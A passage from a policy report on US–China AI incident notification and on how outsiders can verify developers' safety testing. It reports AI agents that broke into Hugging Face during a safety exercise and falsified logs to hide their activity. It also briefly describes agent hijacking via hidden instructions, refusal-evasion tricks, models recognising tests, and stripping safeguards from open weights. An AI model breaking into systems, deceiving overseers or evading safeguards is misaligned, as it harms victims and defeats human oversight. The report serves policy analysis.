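Regular reports of minor incidents would show that a government doesn't conceal everything, though it could still hide a serious incident. Even so, staff on both sides would learn what an ordinary report looks like and whom to ask about it.

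### What victims reveal first

Some incidents come to light whatever the developer does, because they have victims. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage of it, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published detailed reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

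The victim therefore went public four days before the developer identified the culprit. Even if OpenAI had been required to report its agents' attacks and had complied perfectly, it would not have issued a warning during this attack. Reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, so they don't speed up discovery itself. Better monitoring of the agents would have helped more here than a shorter deadline.

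In the second case, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is not a party to the US–China channel, but its statement was public, so Beijing could read it. An incident abroad is hard for any developer or government to conceal, because the victims may be in many countries, most of which have no obligation to keep the incident secret.

Victims can notice damage more easily than they can explain it. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI had not yet traced it to its own agents. If the same agents had attacked a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials would have known that something American was inside the hospital's systems well before they knew whether a laboratory or the US military had sent it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using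 AI. A victim would urgently want to know which it was facing, and a channel can provide information about this that the victim doesn't already have.

A message saying "this was an accident" is still a self-report, and a deliberate attacker would send the same one. It is more credible if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, or if it includes details that help stop the attack, such as the addresses the agents are using and the passwords they have stolen. A deliberate attacker would be reluctant to give those details away.

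### What notification needs first

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Neither government can tell the other about incidents that its own developers haven't reported to it.

Existing rules cover only part of this and bind different parties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. As enacted, it requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to a state agency within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. So does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if it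 does so in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would qualify, since nobody was hurt.

China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require much faster reporting. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. But the measures concern damage to networks and data, so a model that escaped its test environment without harming any network might not trigger them. China has no comprehensive AI law yet. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, called for mandatory incident reporting at a forum in Hong Kong, according to The Free Press Journal.

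Under these two sets of rules, if AI agents from a Californian laboratory broke into a Chinese company, the company might have to tell its authorities within four hours. The laboratory would have up to 15 days after discovering its own role, if it had to report the incident at all. Beijing would then be using the channel to ask questions that Washington couldn't answer.

The second requirement is an agreed threshold, and those suggested so far would cover different events. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The American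 proposal in September concerned incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Under that wording, whether an incident qualifies depends largely on who judges the threat. Huxiu reports that China insists on reciprocity because it does not want one side to control the definition.

Chinese negotiators appear to see the same gap. A social media account run by Chinese state television quoted people involved in the talks as saying they want the next round to settle which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and with what information. The account added that later coordination will be impossible if the two sides can't agree on what a major risk is (UDN, *11月AI對話…中美推風險通報機制 置更廣泛交流框架中*, 2026).

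Too many alerts could also make a hotline less useful. Huxiu cites a count by CLTR, a British organisation, of 306 incidents in July 2026 in which AI systems got out of control. If each required an alert, the hotline would carry about ten a day, and an urgent one could be missed. A high threshold for alerts would avoid this but bring back the long silences that erode trust. The two governments could send immediate alerts for a few defined emergencies and a monthly summary of lesser incidents.

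Finally, a hotline needs staff who can answer it. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Trade negotiators currently run the dialogue because, according to Fudan University's analysis, they already talk often and reliably. They can arrange contacts, but they are unlikely to know whether a log file shows an escaped agent, and a tariff dispute might also shut down the incident line. Sisson thinks that an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, so the duty officers would also need a way to contact them. The planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported among the September results, could provide one if the military and incident lines are connected.

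### Is this as far as the relationship can go?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results may already be near the most that the relationship can accommodate, because the United States leads in AI while China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Statements on both sides support his view. Trump said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not "open it up" to China. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount".

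McGuire told the same panel that the talks could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises his broader aim of agreements that constrain what either country develops, saying this would treat the dialogue like an arms control negotiation. It also says the next phase can't deliver the agreed red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation that Triolo suggests.

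The Brookings position seems right about the near term. Rivalry makes it hard to agree on limits to development, but it is less of an obstacle to warnings that both sides want to receive. Trump's refusal to share technology needn't block warnings either, since a useful alert can identify the systems under attack without revealing how anyone trained the model. Triolo adds that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If a government expected the other side to use its warnings for intelligence or disclose them to the press, it would soon stop sending them.

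## What have American and Chinese developers promised to test, and have they done it?

An agreement on testing would build on existing promises. Most leading developers in both countries have pledged to test their models for safety, but nearly all the evidence on whether they have done so comes from the developers themselves. The pledges also differ more than their similar titles suggest.

### Two sets of promises

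Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese signatory until MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu, signed separate commitments under China's AI Industry Alliance. The alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank.

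The table compares the main duties. The wording comes from *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), both in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

| Duty | Seoul, May 2024 | AI Industry Alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Have red teams (testers who play the attacker) test models before each release or update |
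| Subject of the tests | Severe risks, as each company defines them | For large models, mainly reasoning, decision-making and reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Thresholds | Say what level of risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has reached it | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Stopping | Don't develop or deploy a model if nothing can keep its risks below the thresholds | No such duty |
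| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025, then public information on how the company applies it | Information on a model's abilities, limits and potential risks |
| Outsiders | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" |

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a "surprising consensus" between the two countries' developers in these texts. The developers agree that companies should test their own models by attacking them before release and put someone in charge of safety. But only the Seoul signatories promised to hold a model back. The Chinese text mentions "uncontrollable elements" in advanced systems as a subject for research. A company could keep every promise in that text without testing whether its model helps someone make a weapon.

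The Seoul text also has gaps. It applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer a few months behind the leaders could argue that it has no obligations. Each company also sets its own thresholds. The secrecy clause may matter most for US–China agreements. Companies may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but they promise to share the details with "trusted actors", including their home governments. Z.ai would send its most sensitive results to Beijing, and OpenAI would send its own to Washington. Neither government would learn more than the public about the other country's models.

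### American frameworks and the freedom to rewrite them

Each leading American developer has written a framework that lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds and specifies the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

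The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or voided their pause pledges. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The Seoul commitments let Anthropic and the other signatories "evolve" their approach as long as they explain the change in public, so most rewrites would not break them. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks makes no exception for what competitors do. It would be hard to argue that a developer had kept that promise if it continued past its own threshold because a rival was close behind.

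A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, someone less careful will build the same dangerous model. Companies face the same prisoner's dilemma here as governments. The change also makes verification more valuable, because a company that will stop only if its rivals do needs to know whether they have stopped. The Future of Life Institute notes that the pauses Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed in 2026 would need companies in several countries, including China, to stop together on verifiable terms. Neither proposal defined what would trigger a pause or who would judge it.

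The US government has also added voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to advanced models a month before public release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The administration kept the framework for these reviews confidential. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others wrote to Trump asking him to publish it.

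On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. The external auditor is the most promising part, because the older pledges left outside checks to each company's discretion. But its value depends on what the auditor may see and publish.

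### China's frameworks come mostly from the state

Chinese developers have published little of this kind, and the nearest equivalents come from official bodies. In September 2025, TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. This version calls for regular tests of whether a model could escape its developer's control, and names nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge as a risk. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read it as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. The framework isn't binding, but companies that ignore official guidance in China can lose subsidies, pilot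 projects and goodwill.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework much closer to those of American companies. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. If a model crosses a red line, its development or deployment should stop. The laboratory then tested a range of recent models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The tests covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, self-replication, autonomous AI research and collusion between systems. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading people, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

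So China has researchers who know how to write and apply such a framework. Z.ai, one of its large commercial developers, promised in Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it couldn't keep below its own thresholds, but by June 2026 it had published no framework defining those thresholds.

### What six developers published

The Future of Life Institute collected what each company had published by 3 June 2026 about its flagship model. The table covers two kinds of danger for three American and three Chinese models. Most of these developers have since released newer models.

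| Model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Developer's conclusion | Was the tested version the one released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Red-teaming by 11 experts, virology tasks, attempts to evade DNA-order screening | 35 hacking challenges, 1,507 tasks on known software flaws, attacks on a browser | Uncertain for known weapons, below the threshold for novel ones, cyber ability similar to the previous model | Yes |
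| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 350 virology questions, laboratory problems with expert baselines, protein and DNA design | Hacking challenges, 15 simulated networks, search for flaws in hardened software | "High" but below "Critical" for both | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Multiple-choice and open questions, expert-designed attack scenarios | Two sets of challenges modelled on the stages of real attacks | Below the alert threshold for weapons, above it for cyber but below the critical level | No, but Google described the later changes |
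| DeepSeek V4 | None published | None published | None published | Not stated |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No details published | A score of 43.2% on CyberGym, as a measure of ability | None published | Yes |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | None published | None published | None published | Not stated |

The American reports include enough detail for readers to dispute their conclusions. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with people. For example, it gave 12 scientists with doctorates the same questions about failed laboratory protocols, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. Anthropic also tested versions of Opus 4.7 that it had trained without the usual refusals, because testers learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer. Anthropic's experts found the model good at combining published research but overconfident about whether its suggestions would work, and it needed a lot of their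 guidance in catastrophic scenarios.

Some of the published findings are unfavorable to the developer. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, and it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. Meta found that its Muse Spark model posed a "high risk" for such weapons before safeguards and a "moderate or lower" risk after them, so its decision to release the model depends on the safeguards working. Publishing these results is some evidence of honesty, because a company that only wanted to reassure the public would have left them out.

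Outsiders took part in all three American assessments. The UK AI Security Institute had Opus 4.7 carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network. The full task would take a person more than ten hours, and the model completed about five hours' worth of it. OpenAI used the same institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and two specialist organisations, SecureBio and Irregular. Google DeepMind brought in third-party testers for both its weapons and cyber assessments.

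Z.ai published one cyber result for GLM-5, its score on CyberGym, the same set of 1,507 tasks that Anthropic used. Z.ai published the score to show how capable the model is, without giving a threshold or discussing misuse. A foreign reader can still use the score. If developers in both countries ran a few common benchmarks with the same settings, each government could at least compare models, even if the companies disagreed about what the scores meant.

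American developers usually publish these reports on launch day, so outsiders have no chance to object before the public has the model. OpenAI told the Institute that its outside testing finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company for a time. By then, an accident could already have happened inside the company, or the model could have been stolen.

### Not published and not done

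The three Chinese rows show only that the Institute found no published tests; the developers may still have run some. For GLM-5, the Institute recorded that Z.ai released the same version on which it ran its last safety evaluations. If that is right, Z.ai did run safety evaluations but did not publish the details.

Other evidence also points to unpublished testing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises results that CAICT released in July 2025 for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It anonymised most of the results in its later report, so readers often can't tell which company's model has a problem. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that most of the coding models CAICT tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The developers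 and the Chinese authorities may therefore know a good deal about these models that the US government doesn't.

How much should silence count against a developer? Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.7 chance that a company ran serious weapons tests. In a country where the law requires companies to publish, perhaps 90% of those that ran tests would do so, and after silence the observer's estimate falls to

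(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.19

Where no such law exists and only 20% would publish, the estimate falls much less, to about 0.65. These percentages are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. It would be alarming if OpenAI published nothing, but we can infer almost nothing from DeepSeek's silence. If developers in both countries had a duty to publish, a failure to do so would be informative in either country, even before anyone checked the content of the reports.

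The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Unlike the other duties, this one is itself a duty to publish. Of the seven original signatories, out of 16, that appear in the Institute's comparison, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had a framework by June 2026. Mistral, which is French, and Z.ai had none, sixteen months after the deadline. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* had earlier found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. It also noted that DeepSeek, which signed the first round of the Chinese pledges, was missing from the second.

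Chinese developers' practices may be changing. According to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter from September and October 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, the developer of the Kimi models curbed their use for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek described how it deals with agents that game their training. These steps came after the Institute had finished collecting evidence.

### How far to trust the scores

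The Future of Life Institute later graded the nine companies. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts, one of them based in Beijing, assigned grades from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the American company xAI scored 0.65, below China's Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba (0.87). Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66. In risk assessment, the area closest to the pledges, the top three American companies each got a C+ and all three Chinese companies failed.

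These scores measure disclosure at least as much as safety, so a company could test its models very well and still score badly. The Institute relied mainly on public documents and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Five companies answered its survey, of which only Z.ai was Chinese. The ten indicators for information sharing include answering that survey, reporting to a scheme run by the G7 (a group of rich democracies that China doesn't belong to), and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence.

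The Institute tried to correct for some of this by giving its experts a summary of Chinese regulation. But the experts chose their own weights within each area, and not every expert graded every area, so small differences between companies mean little. The gap in risk assessment is large enough to show a difference in what the public can see despite these problems, but it is weak evidence about what the companies have done.

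### What a developer can do to its own report

A report can be entirely truthful and still mislead, because the developer chose the tests. Anthropic, for example, had wide discretion in concluding that Opus 4.7 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It also relied on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. Anthropic ran task-based tests of the same ability but didn't use them for the decision. That may have been sensible, since the officer probably knows more about the work than anyone could learn from a benchmark. But a Chinese official could not check the conclusion by rerunning tests.

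Thresholds raise a similar problem. The Institute's experts complained that companies rarely express them as numbers, that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisers, and that Meta leaves some thresholds undisclosed. Even a fixed numerical test can stop being useful as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged that its latest models had solved nearly all the standard hacking challenges, so these no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Some models can also recognise when someone is testing them, and even an honest developer can't solve that problem by disclosing more.

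Developers in both countries face commercial pressure. An American developer that reports crossing a threshold may have to delay a product while its competitors sell theirs. Outside testers are also under some pressure, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of them, and other companies say little about whether testers may publish what they find. Chinese developers earn an increasing share of their revenue abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Foreign business customers might insist on published tests, but a report that a model helps with weapons would give foreign governments a reason to ban it.

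DeepSeek has a different incentive. The Asia Society describes it as partly state-owned and says its valuation depends on its status as a national champion and on expected state support. Such a company would probably consider how officials would react before publishing an embarrassing finding, though there is no public evidence that officials have suppressed one.

The US government also affects what developers disclose. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the process that began with the June order as classified, incomplete and focused on cyber risks. As the process grows, the most serious results about American models may move from public reports into government files. That could make the models safer but leave Beijing knowing less about them than it does now.

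### Where the law adds weight

American states have started to turn the voluntary frameworks into legal obligations. California requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and how far outside evaluators took part. New York and Illinois have passed similar rules. California also forbids materially false statements about these risks. Developers such as Anthropic can still change their frameworks, but California requires them to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of any significant change.

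California's fines are small, at most $1 million per violation. If launching on time were worth $50 million to a company, the fine alone would deter a false report only if the probability of detection were above 50/51, or about 98%, by the deterrence formula in the first section. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost of being caught, perhaps by far more than the fine. The law also lets developers choose their own thresholds, so a company with lax standards can comply by describing them accurately.

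Illinois goes further with a law, signed in July 2026, that will require independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could find out what readers of a public report cannot, such as whether a developer ran every test it listed, left out bad results or tested a different version from the one it sold. For a foreign government, this would be the most useful kind of domestic check, because the auditor's reputation would be at stake as well as the developer's. Beijing would still have to trust an American auditor to report an American company's failures.

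China's rules are binding, but they mostly cover risks other than frontier risks. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a provider must carry out a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. The assessment follows a national standard. The 2024 version required a model to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 test questions, and to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse. This standard is more precise than most American frameworks, but its questions concern matters such as political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. The Future of Life Institute finds no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for AI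 developers.

Penalties under Chinese law can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service or remove it from app stores. In one campaign against AI misuse, regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products by July 2026, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Chinese developers therefore have strong reasons to be truthful in their filings, and the state could add weapons or loss-of-control tests to those filings without building a new system. For now, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said in an interview quoted by ChinAI, frontier safety depends mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government".

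A draft standard from Shanghai suggests what an expansion might look like. It lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangerous abilities of large models, but its evaluation requirements for developers cover only cyberattacks. It also calls for a detailed report of methods and of false positives and negatives, which would be more useful to an outsider than a certificate.

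Even if the filings improved, neither government would have an obvious office to vouch for them to the other. The Asia Society counts at least nine American agencies with some role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. China's ministries, regulators and security services have similarly overlapping roles.

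## How could an outsider check a safety claim without entering the laboratory?

When a developer announces that it has tested a model and that the model is safe enough to release, it is making several claims, and the evidence for each is in a different place. A foreign government can therefore check some of them without having anyone inside the company.

### What the sentence claims

The announcement implies that:

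- the developer ran the tests;
- it ran them on this model, rather than on a weaker or better-behaved version;
- the testers made an adequate effort to bring out what the model can do;
- the tests produced the reported results;
- the model now in use is the one they tested.

"Safe enough" adds a judgement about how much risk to accept, which no test can settle.

Effort, which evaluators call elicitation, is the easiest of these to overlook. They give the model tools, clear instructions and several attempts, and may switch off its refusals. A developer that is advertising a model wants high scores and will do all this unasked, but it has a reason to stop trying early if a high score would delay the launch.

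Scher and Thiergart add that the process has to be secure for both parties. The developer doesn't want the tester to copy the model, and the tester doesn't want the developer to see the questions and train the model on the answers.

### Retesting open weights

With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, an outsider can avoid most of these problems by running its own tests on the released file.

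The US and UK governments have published tests of this kind on Chinese models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), started with three DeepSeek models (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). CAISI (2026) then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The two institutes also jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

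| Published | Model and tester | Design | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, by CAISI | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | With a common trick for evading refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, by CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them held back from the public | About eight months behind the leading American models |
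| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, by CAISI | Nine benchmarks of ability, plus tests of safeguards and hijacking | Overall ability like that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, by UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks with five attempts each, plus attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four months on the short tasks and by nearly seven on the networks |
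| July 2026 | Kimi K3, by both | 41 tasks in exploiting browser flaws, and ten attempts at a 32-step network attack | Reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, on graduate-level science questions and a mathematics competition. The matching scores suggest that CAISI had set the model up properly and that Z.ai had measured the same model. CAISI then ran tests for which Z.ai had published no results, covering cyberattacks, safeguards and agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document turn an AI agent against its user.

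The safeguard results depended heavily on how CAISI asked. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits step by step. Publishing only the first result would have been quite misleading, even though the result was true. The model resisted hijacking fairly well. Publicly known attacks never worked, and it withstood tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as American closed models.

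DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests matters. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. By CAISI's, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public set of software problems, it scored 74%, close to the 79% of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, CAISI's private test, it scored 44%, while Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so a private test is harder to game. CAISI had also fixed its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. DeepSeek's figures may still be accurate, and CAISI reproduced the one it checked.

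But CAISI has its own interests. Its 2025 results came with a statement from the US Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It points out that an independent index shows a steady gap between the two countries' models, while CAISI shows a widening one. Chinese researchers can rerun the public part of CAISI's work, but not PortBench, because CAISI keeps its questions secret.

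Agreement between testers helps outsiders check a safety claim. CAISI and UK AISI used largely different tasks, and both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. A Chinese official would give that finding more weight if a laboratory in a neutral country reached it too. Repeating the tests is cheap. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network costs roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

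Retesting a model reveals little about how it will behave after other people modify it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model for a few thousand dollars of computing. CAISI didn't test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so its safeguard figures show only how easily someone could misuse the model by typing requests. Once the weights are public, refusals protect against very little, so a safety claim has to rest on what the model cannot do.

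### Only one side's best models are open

The leading American models are closed. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, but the House committee's report finds that no American open-weight model is competitive on price and performance. The US government can therefore download and retest many of China's best models, but the Chinese government can do this only with weaker American ones.

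CAISI also has access to American models that the public doesn't. Its GLM-5.2 report includes scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has offered only to selected organisations. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of three American models without their usual filters. No Chinese institute is known to have comparable access.

This advantage for Washington may be shrinking. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba has released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights. This is the clearest case of a closed Chinese flagship. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety and security testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and then published them. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service before publishing its weights.

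Chinese law may soon push further in this direction. A government draft published in October 2026 would restrict exports of the core technology, including weights, of models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. That would cover Kimi K3, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists training with 10^26 FLOP as another threshold. The draft promises an easier procedure for open-source exports, possibly with automatic licences, and does not restrict access through websites and programming interfaces. The public consultation ended on 15 November. The effect will depend on how freely officials grant licences.

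Chinese developers publish weights mainly for commercial reasons, and they can stop whenever those reasons change. An agreement that relied on retesting would need a promise of continued access to the weights. Without that promise, every embarrassing report from CAISI would give Chinese developers another reason to withhold the next model's weights.

Developers have also begun to weaken models before release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This probably makes the released models safer. But an outsider who tests the weakened version learns little about the stronger one, which the developer may still have.

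### Testing a model that stays on its developer's servers

Anyone with an account can send questions to a closed model through its public interface. The answers come from the whole service, including any filters and hidden instructions, so they are good evidence of what a customer could obtain today but poor evidence of what the model could do without the filters.

The developer also controls which model answers. It could recognise a tester's account and send those questions to a safer version, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software recognised a laboratory test. Testers could use ordinary-looking accounts instead, but a Chinese institute that secretly sent thousands of test questions to an American model would look just like a company trying to copy it. The House committee says that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest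 answers from American models and copy their abilities.

A developer can solve some of this by giving an outside organisation access to the model before launch, often without its usual filters. The outside testers then do their own testing and see the results themselves, while there is still time to object. They usually can't tell whether the developer later releases the same model.

Limited access also limits what testers can conclude. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. Because of the way the model was hosted, they ran only selected cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. Even so, the results gave network defenders a few days' warning.

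Embedded evaluators, staff of an outside organisation who work inside the company for months, would see more because they can look at its logs, failed tests and unreleased models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. The attraction for a foreign government is that it doesn't have to send anyone itself.

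A government that relies on outside evaluators to inspect a laboratory has to trust them. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill may be slow to criticise it, and Beijing would have as much reason to distrust an American evaluator as an American auditor. A sensible arrangement would let both governments approve the evaluating organisation and have it publish a short statement every month, for example that the company had shown it every model and test record it asked for. If the evaluator didn't publish the statement, both governments would know that something was wrong, even if it couldn't disclose what.

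### Fingerprints and sealed tests

Of these methods, only the embedded evaluator links the tested model to the released one. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can also do this for files. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 binary digits long. The same file always gives the same number, while changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

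A developer could publish the fingerprint of the model it tested without revealing anything useful about the model. If it later released the weights, anyone could compute the fingerprint of the download and compare the two. If it kept the model closed, outsiders could make the comparison only if a person or trusted device had access to the servers.

The method detects any change to a model's files but doesn't measure how the model behaves. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. Compression barely changed the scores CAISI checked, but it would have changed the fingerprint. A developer could also remove the filters around a model without changing the weights, and the fingerprint of the weights would still match. An agreement would therefore need fingerprints for each version in use and for the filters and instructions. Baker and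 colleagues argue that much of the verification problem is the same whatever the rule, because checkers have to establish which models, data and code a developer used, and can then run the tests they want.

Fingerprints can also show whether a test plan has been changed. If a developer publishes the fingerprint of its plan before testing and the plan itself afterwards, outsiders can check that it didn't drop inconvenient questions in between.

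A secure environment would go further by running agreed tests on a secret model and revealing only the result. It would work roughly like this:

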